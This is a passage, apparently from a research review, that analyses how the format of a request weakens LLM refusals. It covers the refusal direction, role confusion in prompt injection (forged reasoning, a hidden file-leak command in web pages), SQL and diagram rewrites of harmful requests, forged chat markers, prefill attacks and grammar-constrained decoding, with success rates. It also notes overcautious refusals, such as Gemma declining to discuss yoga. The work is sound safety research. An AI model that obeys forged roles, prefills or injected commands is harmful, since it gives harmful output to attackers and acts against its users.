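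*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model can carry a clear internal signal of harm while it continues a harmful answer. The paper inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content much better than its state at the answer's own tokens, and the separation improved as the answer continued.

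### The refusal direction

Each layer of a network turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction may correspond to a concept. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

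For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They did this at several layers and token positions and kept the vector r that best controlled refusal. Replacing each activation x with x − (r̂ · x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, removes the part of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged.

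The models largely stopped refusing JailbreakBench's harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction. Adding r to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because the researchers changed the activations directly, these results are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

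In Qwen 1.8B Chat, one GCG-style suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction across 128 harmful requests to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The GCG-style suffix also shifted the attention of key parts of the network from the harmful instruction to itself. These results link a change in the input to a change in the refusal signal, but only for one suffix on one small model.

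Even in the original study, the refusal direction did not fully control refusal. After the researchers permanently removed it from Llama-2 7B's parameters, the model complied with 79.9% of HarmBench's test requests without a system message, but with only 22.6% with its default one. Qwen 7B showed no such drop. Something in Llama-2's response to its system message still prevented harmful answers without the refusal direction.

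Other researchers have since found more structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those prompted by safety concerns or unclear requests, and found a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with others that shape the style of the refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful.

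Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, applied these methods to a change of format. They took multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark and removed the answer options to make open-ended versions. Llama-3.1-8B refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions and Qwen3-8B far fewer, but both refused almost none of the multiple-choice ones. The models also chose the correct letter about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

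The researchers measured cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. This measure is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Questions that the model usually refused scored about 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 to 0.038 as multiple choice, while harmless requests scored about 0.03. The multiple-choice format thus removed most of the refusal signal before the model began to respond.

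They then disabled ten attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, which they had picked for contributing to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but since a refusal remained very unlikely, those heads explain only part of the effect. The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker, and they treat their refusal-direction measurements on that model as suggestive.

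### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how a model represents who wrote each part of the text, whereas the explanations so far concern what a model does with a harmful request. The paper argues that writing style influences this representation more than role markers do, so text that sounds like a trusted speaker gains that speaker's authority.

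To measure the represented role, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a token's activations as input. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one in turn inside the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning (the model's working notes), assistant and tool. This produced about 1,250 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. Because the words were identical across roles, the probe could only use the markers to tell the roles apart. In ordinary conversations, messages with user markers also sound like user messages, so a probe could have learned either the markers or the style.

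The probe gives each token a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues first applied it to a conversation about growing tomatoes that they had generated with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for user text and 5% for assistant text. Without any markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user markers, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

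They repeated the conflict test on four open-weight models with 200 real conversations. They placed user messages inside tool markers, roughly where a command hidden in a web page would appear. If the markers determined the represented role, the user score would fall to about zero.

| Model | User score inside user markers | User score inside tool markers | Tool score inside tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
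| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

In the paper's first check, the probes accurately identified the role markers around neutral web text, so the markers do leave a trace inside the network. The evidence supports the claim that a distinctive style usually outweighs these markers, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that the network has no internal boundary between roles.

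To test whether this affects safety, Ye and colleagues wrote user messages containing text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified complying. They tested StrongREJECT's 313 requests on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and four closed OpenAI models: o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The forged reasoning raised success rates from between 0% and 4% to an average of about 60%. Irrelevant justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered little.

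The style of the forged reasoning strongly affected the attack's success. When another model rewrote the reasoning in ordinary language but kept the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged text had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten text (20% in a separate table in the paper). Across 626 attempts on that model, half with each version, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

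The link also held for prompt injection. The researchers hid the same command, to leak a file, in web pages that a gpt-oss-20b agent had to summarise, and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command's user score was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Some framings claimed to come from the user, which could have made the attack more effective for other reasons. In a regression that controlled for the claimed role, the coefficient still implies that a ten-percentage-point increase in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

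A model's internal representation of a text's role can also depend on the text's position. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of a sequence had a system score near 100%, while a correctly marked system message inserted at the 100th token scored about 5%. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of system to user scores helped predict which instruction the model would follow. The ratio ranked a random failure above a random success 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length.

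All of these experiments changed the text and then measured activations and behavior. None edited the role representation directly, whereas Arditi and colleagues did edit the refusal direction. Rewriting forged reasoning may also change other features that make it effective, so the evidence that role confusion itself causes compliance is good but incomplete.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can measure a format's effect along the refusal direction, but the direction does not explain why the format has that effect. The other four accounts are compatible with each other but require different tests.

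| Explanation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | A familiar format weakens refusal, and removing its demands on the answer restores it |
| Mismatched generalisation | Formats work better the rarer they are in safety training, provided the model can read them |
| Shallow safety training | Success depends on the first few tokens of the answer, however the request is written |
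| Role confusion | Removing a speaker's style from the text, without changing its argument, restores refusal |

The multiple-choice results favor the competing-objectives explanation. Multiple-choice questions are a familiar format, and Epifantsev and colleagues traced the loss of refusal to the instruction to answer with a letter, whether it appeared in the system message or the user's. But safety training may contain few multiple-choice questions that the model should refuse, which could also contribute. Training a model on such refusals and then testing it on a different restrictive format would help separate the two explanations. If missing training examples were the main cause, the new format should weaken refusal only to the extent that it was also missing from training.

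Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately would be a more direct test. If a format made the model stop representing a request as harmful, that would point to mismatched generalisation. If the harmfulness signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell, competing objectives would be more likely, because the model would still have recognised the harm. Epifantsev and colleagues measured only refusal, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

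Shallow safety training best explains attacks that control the start of an answer, such as prefills and some output schemas. It is a weaker explanation for attacks that rewrite a request as code or a data record, because the model can still open with a refusal. Something else must make that refusal less likely, and shallow training could then explain why the model doesn't recover. Role confusion fits attacks that forge markers or imitate speakers, but a plain data record doesn't imitate a speaker, so there is no obvious reason for it to gain authority this way.

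These probes need a model's activations, so outsiders cannot run them on a closed model. They can only check whether its behavior changes as the open-weight results would suggest. Ye and colleagues did this with o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, and removing the reasoning style sharply reduced attack success on all of them. That makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but the test was a favorable one because OpenAI also trained gpt-oss, on which the researchers had measured the link between role scores and success.

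The closed models also differed from one another. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini, as it did on both gpt-oss models, but only 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models. The GPT-5 models might represent roles more accurately, or they might confuse roles just as often but have additional safety training that prevents the harmful answer. Probes on gpt-oss cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

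## Experiments with requests rewritten in formal syntax

If format weakens refusal because of mismatched generalisation, a model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request written in a database language that safety training rarely covers. Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *StructTransform* with eight formal languages, including two that language models invented for the study.

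### Wording and syntax

Yoosuf and colleagues distinguish two ways of disguising a request. A content transformation changes the wording but keeps the request in ordinary language, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or giving it to a character in a role-play. A structure transformation rewrites the request in a data format, a query language or another notation with its own grammar.

Take a harmless request: "List the European cities with more than two million people." A content transformation might put the sentence into French, or have a geography teacher ask it. A structure transformation might turn it into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases:

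`SELECT name FROM cities WHERE continent = 'Europe' AND population > 2000000;`

The model can treat the query as a question and write out the matching rows from what it learned in training, even though it has no database of cities.

Rewriting a request as an SQL query changes the expected answer as well as the request. The expected answer is rows of a table, so a polite refusal would look out of place. The model can still write one, whereas an output schema would prevent it. An attack that works in SQL could therefore succeed because safety training didn't cover SQL, or because the expectation of rows makes the model less likely to refuse.

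The boundary between the two categories is also blurry. Yoosuf and colleagues count encodings such as hexadecimal as changes of wording, though hexadecimal looks less like English than the query above. Wei and colleagues had treated Base64 and JSON as examples of the same problem.

### Results on models from 2024

The study used 159 HarmBench requests. Another model, DeepSeek V3, rewrote each request in the chosen format, and HarmBench's classifier judged the target's answers. If an attempt failed, DeepSeek wrote a new version, up to ten. A request counted as successful if any version succeeded. The plain requests apparently got only one attempt each.

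The last column below is calculated from the plain results. It gives the highest rate that ten independent attempts with the plain request could be expected to reach, if the single-attempt rate is accurate.

| Model | Plain request, one attempt | JSON, up to ten | SQL, up to ten | Ceiling for ten plain attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6% | 83.7% | 86.8% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 7.5% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 54% |
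| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 62.3% | 96.2% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% | 6% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures describe safety training as it stood in 2024. The figures for the closed models may also reflect outside filters. Yoosuf and colleagues reached those models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the company hosting the model. OpenRouter, the host and the provider can each block messages, and the researchers could not see which filters were active.

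The format made the most difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model tested with all eight languages. Each attempt counts separately in the refusal rates below.

| Format | Kind | ASR per request | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Query language | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Cypher | Query language | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| Protocol Buffers | Data format | 27.7% | 57.2% |
| Language invented by GPT-4o | Invented | 23.3% | 72.0% |
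| JSON | Data format | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| XML | Data format | 14.5% | 80.8% |
| YAML | Data format | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| Language invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Invented | 9.4% | 83.8% |

Both query languages succeeded on more than 80% of requests, while no data format reached 30%. The researchers suggest that JSON did poorly because it already appears in public collections of jailbreaks, which developers may have used to train their models. That would not explain why the invented languages also did poorly.

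Attacks succeeded most often when they changed both the wording and the syntax of a request. Adding two changes of wording, an encoding and a role-play, to JSON requests raised the success rate on Claude from 17.0% to 93.7%. On Llama-3.2-90B, the encoding and role-play succeeded on 36% of requests in plain English, JSON alone succeeded on 78.6%, and all three together succeeded on 94.3%.

Yoosuf and colleagues conclude from results like these that safety training generalises reasonably well to changes of wording but poorly to changes of syntax. Their own baseline complicates this. For the baseline, they ran 29 wording-based attacks from Wei and colleagues' work on each request and counted the request as a success if any attack worked. This succeeded on 90.6% of requests on Llama-3.2-90B, more than either JSON or SQL alone. On Claude it succeeded on 34.0%, twice as many as JSON but far fewer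 than SQL. The wording attacks took an average of 12 to 14 attempts for each success, compared with two to four for the formats.

### Retries, lenient judges and vaguer requests

Some of the gap may come from repeated attempts, because each rewritten request had ten chances and each plain one had one. Retries could in principle explain the whole gap for Llama-3.2-3B, where the upper bound on the success rate for ten plain attempts is about as high as the JSON and SQL results. They could not explain the whole gap for SQL on Claude, where that upper bound is 6%.

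The refusal rates are stronger evidence that format had an effect, because they count each attempt separately and extra attempts cannot lower them. Claude refused 99.4% of the plain requests but only 7.9% of the SQL versions. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell from 79.3% to 13.1% with JSON and to zero with SQL.

Yoosuf and colleagues also built a benchmark with eight disguised versions of each request and tried each version once. On average, each version succeeded on 57% of requests with Claude and 55% with Llama-3.2-90B. Several of the eight combined a format with changes of wording, so these averages do not measure the effect of syntax alone. When a request counted as successful if any of its eight versions worked, the success rate was 100% for both models.

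OpenAI's o1, which reasons about safety policies before it answers, resisted better. The first version of the attack succeeded on 46.5% of requests. The researchers then tried three more versions on only the remaining requests, which brought the total success rate to 78%.

A lenient classifier could inflate all the figures. Two people reviewed 100 of the study's answers and counted 63 and 56 successes, while the classifier had counted 62. The totals are close, but the kappa scores of 0.64 and 0.59 mean that the evaluators often disagreed about individual answers. The 100 answers were also a random sample from the study's experiments, so they can't show whether the classifier is more lenient towards rows of data than towards prose. If the classifier were as precise here as Gao measured, the SQL result on Claude would fall from 88.7% to about 74%, still far above the plain result.

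The format of a request can affect a judge's score by changing the length of the answer. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) compressed multi-turn attacks into single messages with a fixed layout. On GPT-4.1, longer answers tended to get higher scores from a judge that used a StrongREJECT-style rubric (correlation 0.34). A layout based on Python code produced answers averaging about 6,600 characters, almost five times as long as those from a bulleted layout. Both layouts succeeded 52% of the time, so length did not decide the outcome, but a judge that gives longer answers higher scores could favour formats that call for long output.

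The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for success. In preliminary runs, Kim and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.25 out of 1 as a success, and the rate was 65%. After they raised the threshold to 0.70, the rate was 45%. The preliminary figure comes from only 26 trials, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

The third possibility is that the rewritten requests were vaguer than the originals. If DeepSeek turned a request for exact instructions into a query for "information" about a subject, a model might answer because the query asks for less. HarmBench's classifier partly guards against this by comparing the answer with the original request, but it can still pass an answer that covers the right subject without much useful detail.

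A simple control would translate each query back into an English sentence and send that to the model. If the sentences succeeded as often as the queries, lost meaning would be a better explanation for the result than syntax. If the sentences rarely succeeded, the case that syntax matters would be stronger.

Some of the answers were certainly usable. Yoosuf and colleagues used a JSON-based attack to make Llama-3.2-3B write 1,000 fraudulent text messages, and a classifier trained to detect such messages had an F1 score of 0.61 on them, down from 0.94 on real ones. But scam messages are short and easy to write, so this result is weak evidence about requests that require expertise. For harder material, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers who argue that a frontier model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

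### The same content in different formats on GPT-5.4

In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (April 2026) published a comparison that avoids two of these problems. They gave GPT-5.4 the same content in several formats and made 50 attempts with each format, ten for each of five harmful requests.

| Format | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 0% |
| Same content as plain question and answer | 0% |
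| Same content as Python functions | 22% |
| Same content in an abstract task framing | 58% |

The difference between 0% and 58% cannot come from extra attempts or a vaguer request, because the harmful request stayed in plain, readable English throughout. This difference is better evidence that format has an effect than anything in the 2025 study. One automated judge scored all the answers without a human check. It could be more lenient towards some formats, but it would have to be wrong very often to produce a gap this large.

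It is much less certain how far the result extends beyond those five requests. With their best settings, Polyakov and Kuznetsov reached a 100% success rate on the same five. They then tried these settings on 20 HarmBench requests, ten times each, and succeeded in 24% of attempts. One request succeeded every time and eight never did. Harassment requests succeeded in 75% of attempts, and requests about violence in 2%. In a separate survey of ten OpenAI models, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was only 1.7%, and no attempts succeeded against six of the models. The paper describes the survey as using the same best settings but does not explain the gap between 24% and 1.7%.

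No published work appears to have retested StructTransform's data formats and query languages on models released in 2026. The closest substitute is the Python version in the GPT-5.4 comparison, which differs from those formats in other ways. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that could be used for a proper retest. It rebuilds published attacks and runs them all with the same settings and judging, because small choices in either can change the result.

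Indirect evidence suggests that the 2024 figures are too high for current models. Kim and colleagues tried their structured messages on five models from 2025, with 500 attempts on each. Success rates were 65% on Qwen3-235B, 64% on GPT-4.1 and 47% on Claude 4 Sonnet, but zero on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Layout mattered much less than the model, with each layout averaging between 33% and 37% across the five models. Tests on more recent Claude models have also found near-zero success for disguises fixed in advance.

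### Requests drawn as diagrams

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can also draw a request as a diagram. In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 turn harmful requests into flowcharts, typically with 30 to 50 boxes. They sent each image to the target model with a neutral instruction to analyse it. The main test used 100 requests and allowed up to three attempts per image.

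Across six models, the diagrams succeeded 92% of the time on average, ranging from 82% on Claude 4 Sonnet to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same requests succeeded 28% of the time in their original wording and 52% after the researchers reworded them with a fictional scenario. The reworded text succeeded 53% of the time when typed into an image and 48% when paired with an unrelated photograph. Rewording therefore raised the success rate by about 24 points, and the diagrams added about 40 more.

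This comparison favours the diagrams because Luo and colleagues tried each one on a test model first and revised it if it failed. They report keeping only the images that succeeded, but they did not select the reworded text this way. The test models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5, which are also three of the six targets, so the high rates on those three are partly a result of the selection. The rates on the other three are more informative and are still high.

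Three of the ten request categories are legal, financial and health advice, which many people would not consider harmful and which models may answer even without the rewriting. When those categories are excluded, the success rate is still about 93% on GPT-5, 90% on GPT-4o and 77% on Claude.

Two smaller checks used 20 requests per model. In one, rewording the instruction changed the number of successful requests by at most one on any model. In the other, the researchers told the model to work out the purpose of the image before answering, which lowered success by 5 to 25 percentage points, or one to five requests.

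Luo and colleagues argue that the attack works by overloading the model, because reading the diagram draws its attention away from safety. Their own results raise doubts about this, since a model that can follow forty boxes should not be overloaded by ten. Cutting the diagrams to ten boxes or fewer changed the success rate by no more than four points on four of the models, lowered it by 14 points on GPT-5 and raised it by 20 on Claude. The success rate fell by 30 to 74 points with five boxes or fewer, but a diagram that small may have too little room to convey the request in detail.

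### Surface patterns or concepts

Yoosuf and colleagues infer that safety training mostly teaches models to react to patterns of tokens rather than to recognise harmful concepts. The difference in how often Claude refused the SQL and JSON versions supports this inference, because a model that responded only to the meaning of a request should have refused both about equally often.

But Claude also refused 84% of attempts in one invented language and 72% in the other. Its safety training could not have included these languages, so it must have responded to something other than familiar syntax. It may have recognized the purpose of the requests. It may also have responded to dangerous words, since a translation into formal syntax usually keeps the important nouns, or have been more likely to refuse any request in strange notation. Testing harmless requests in the same two languages would help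 to check the last possibility, which is a concern because Claude v1.3 refused harmless role-play.

The GPT-5.4 results make it less likely that a simple reaction to dangerous words is the whole explanation. Those words were equally visible in both versions, but the plain version never succeeded, while the abstract one succeeded 58% of the time. If GPT-5.4 was relying on surface patterns, those patterns must have included the layout of the whole message.

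Zhao and colleagues found that a model can also recognise a harmful concept and still fail to refuse. Yoosuf and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so they could not tell whether Claude missed the harm in an SQL query or recognised it and answered anyway.

Luo and colleagues examined activations in two small open-weight models and found that their diagrams produced almost no activity along the refusal direction in either. Yet the attack succeeded 57% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 16% on Llama-3.2-11B, so a missing refusal signal was not enough for the attack to succeed. The researchers suggest that smaller models cannot fully read the diagrams, in which case a model might give a useless answer without refusing.

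The evidence supports the claim that refusal in these models depended on the form of a request as well as its meaning. Yoosuf and colleagues go further and expect developers to need separate training for each format, and perhaps for each combination of format and wording. The zero success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other OpenAI models give some reason to doubt this, because their developers are unlikely to have trained them on every layout tested. Either the models' safety training generalised across formats or a filter outside the model blocked the attacks, and the published success rates are not enough to tell which.

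## Experiments that put text into the model's own answer

When a request is rewritten as an SQL query, the model can still begin its answer with a refusal. Other attacks interfere with the answer itself. An attacker can forge the role markers that open the assistant's turn, prefill the first words of the answer, or use constrained decoding to block the words of a refusal. These attacks work because a chat model continues whatever text is, or appears to be, in its own turn, and a refusal is often an unlikely continuation.

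Suppose developers have trained a cooking assistant to decline questions about other subjects. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it will probably reply that it only discusses food. But if somebody asks the same model the same question and also writes "The capital of France is" at the start of its answer, the most probable next word is "Paris".

If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues argue, a prefill skips the positions where that training is strongest.

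### Imitated role markers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ChatBug* that developers train chat models on a fixed template that users don't have to follow. They tested two changes to the template on the 520 requests in AdvBench. One removed the template's markers, so the model received bare text. The other wrote past the end of the user's message and put a short agreeable opening in the assistant's turn, which amounts to a prefill. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe content, judged the answers.

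| Model | Plain request | Markers removed | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | – | 24.2% |

The dashes mark services whose interfaces did not let the researchers remove the markers. All eight models are now obsolete, so the table is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that the weakness was not confined to one company's training. The effect of the opening also varied between models. Writing it for the particular request raised the success rate from 8.5% to 83.1% on Claude 2.1 but lowered it from 24.2% to 11.0% on Claude 3 Opus.

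Jiang and colleagues also replaced each open-weight model's template with one from another model. Llama-3 then complied with at most 1.5% of requests, compared with 50% when the markers were missing altogether. It apparently kept refusing as long as something in the text looked like an assistant's turn. Vicuna, however, complied with 37.9% of requests under one of the replacement templates.

By 2025, the second of these changes no longer had much effect when an attacker could only type into a user message. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu and colleagues tested it on four newer open-weight models and got an average success rate of 29.0%, against 28.0% for plain requests. They explain that hosting software encloses everything the user types in the model's template, so a genuine marker for a new assistant turn comes after the forged one. The forged opening is then no longer the last thing the model reads.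 Most large providers had also withdrawn the older interfaces that accepted a bare token sequence.

MetaBreak is a forged-marker attack that allows for this extra material. Zhu and colleagues tested it on SorryBench, a set of 440 requests in 44 categories, and used the benchmark's judge.

| Model | Plain request | MetaBreak | MetaBreak with markers filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.6% | 87.3% | 39.1% |
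| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.3% | 45.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10.2% | 45.5% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 37.7% | 69.8% | 26.8% |
| Average | 28.0% | 62.0% | 26.4% |

Filtering the markers out of the user's text brought the average success rate back to about the level of plain requests. In a separate control, the researchers replaced each special token with a random ordinary one and kept the rest of the attack, and the average was 28.6%. The added text had hardly any effect without the markers, so they account for nearly all of the attack's effect. According to the same paper, however, an attacker who has the model's parameters can regain much of the success lost to the filter. That method can't be used against closed models.

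The 62.0% also covers many requests that are not especially dangerous. SorryBench includes legal advice and religious promotion, and Llama-3.3 answered every plain request in the religion category. MetaBreak had its clearest advantages over other attacks in categories such as false advertising and legal advice. One legal-advice request is for a lease for a house in New Jersey, which some developers may never have intended their models to refuse.

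A manual check suggests that the judge's errors roughly cancelled out. The researchers reviewed 25 answers that the judge had counted as successes and 25 that it had counted as failures. They disagreed with 16% of the successes and 20% of the failures, and concluded that the true success rate was higher than reported. But the reported rate averaged 62%, so errors among the successes carry more weight. The corrected rate is 0.62 × 0.84 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 60%, which is too close to 62% to distinguish with so small a sample.

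Zhu and colleagues attacked two closed models without forging any markers. Developers who use an API can label messages as the assistant's, and the provider's software adds the real markers. The researchers used this to present their own text as the model's earlier answers. The attack's success rate rose from 23.4% to 55.5% on GPT-4.1 and from 23.6% to 59.1% on Claude Opus 4. A filter on user text would not have prevented this, because the markers were genuine and only the messages' stated authorship was false.

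### Prefill on open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest study of prefills so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 models, trying 115 prefills (five versions of each of 23 kinds) on each ClearHarm request. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference in results. They counted an answer as a success only if two safety models, neither of which saw the prefill, both rated it strongly harmful.

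The study reports two success rates for each model. The first is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded. The second is the share for which at least one of the five versions of a single kind of prefill succeeded, using the kind that worked best on that model.

The paper's main comparison covers six large, recent models. Across all 115 attempts, prefills succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly all of the models and on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant. The best single kind of prefill succeeded on about 32% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for the other four. Some of these models were already weak without prefills. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 attempts without a prefill, so prefills could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most reliably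 without a prefill, but the best kind of prefill succeeded on over 90% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

Success depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. On average across the six models, a general expression of willingness succeeded on 19.6% of requests, one that named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and the most effective kind of prefill on 73.7%. In 2024, a short general opening had worked on 84.2% of requests to Llama-3. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models resist the best-known opening much better than they resist prefills in general.

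Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to define a successful attack. When the prefill was at the start of the reasoning, most of these models wrote the harmful material there and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the material was usually well organised and detailed. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can read the reasoning, but a user of a service that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal.

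Reasoning protected gpt-oss-120b more than the others. Prefills in its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests even with all 115 attempts, because the model usually went on to note that the request was not allowed. When it had to answer without reasoning first, they succeeded on at least 99%. This also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2% with almost every kind of prefill. Accuracy may fall less on questions that mainly require factual knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond's science questions it fell by 14.8 points on average. A prefill tailored to the model had a 92.2% success rate and lowered MATH-500 accuracy by only 4.8 points, so the loss of ability is not a dependable safeguard.

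Neither judge checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The requests were fairly general and needed little reasoning, so it is unclear how well prefills work for specialised technical requests.

People who have a model's parameters can attack it in other ways besides prefilling its answer. The researchers compared prefilling with plain requests to versions of three models that others had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. With five attempts per request, the edited versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, about the same as prefilling achieved when the attacker could use every kind of prefill. Making an open-weight model immune to prefills would therefore not stop people from getting harmful answers from edited copies.

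### Prefill on closed services

An attacker can use a prefill on a closed model only if the provider's API accepts one. Struppek and colleagues say that several providers' APIs do, but don't name the providers. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues had already supplied the beginning of an answer to GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, and to Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. In 2025, the APIs for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 accepted messages that MetaBreak had labeled as the assistant's.

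An API that accepts assistant messages may not support prefill. The provider's software may close the last supplied message and open a new assistant turn, so the model starts a fresh answer and can still refuse, although the earlier text may influence it. With a true prefill, the message stays open and the model continues it. A developer can tell the two apart with a harmless test, such as ending the message halfway through "Wednesday" and seeing whether the model finishes the word.

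A provider can stop accepting prefill when it releases a new model, so these experiments don't show which closed services accept it in October 2026. The only ways to find out are to check the current documentation for each model or to run a test like the one above.

Whether prefill attacks transfer from open-weight to closed models depends on the interface as well as on how similar the models are. A 99% success rate for prefills on gpt-oss-120b does not predict the result on an API that rejects prefills, even if the model behind it has the same weakness. If the API accepts prefills, the open-weight result is relevant, but the provider may still have filters that catch the request or the answer.

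### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can have a similar effect without supplying any text. At a given step, let P(v) be the model's probability for token v, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities over all tokens that the grammar or schema allows. The new probability is

P_G(v) = P(v) / Z if the grammar allows v, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose an application asks a model whether a film review is positive or negative, and the model is likely to decline because the review is in a language it reads badly. For simplicity, treat each possible reply as one token. The model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95, "positive" 0.03 and "negative" 0.02. The schema allows only the last two, so Z, their total probability, is 0.05. The refusal drops to 0, "positive" becomes 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, and "negative" becomes 0.4. The application receives an ordinary verdict, with no sign that the model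 would have declined 95% of the time without the schema.

The method works as developers intend on ordinary tasks. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that the method should not make a model perform worse if the prompt, the expected format and the grammar all agree, because the grammar then excludes only invalid outputs. A safety refusal breaks that condition because the grammar excludes the reply that developers trained the model to give.

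Zhang, Lu and Li (June 2026) ran the cleanest test of this effect in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*. They sent the same 502 requests for malicious programs to ten models with and without an ordinary Python grammar, which had no harmful content. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful and, as a stricter test, whether the code did what the request asked for. The table averages the paper's results over its two benchmarks for each group of models.

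| Models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, with grammar | Working as requested, no grammar | Working as requested, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Three hosted by Fireworks AI | 17.6% | 77.1% | 8.6% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 28.6% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

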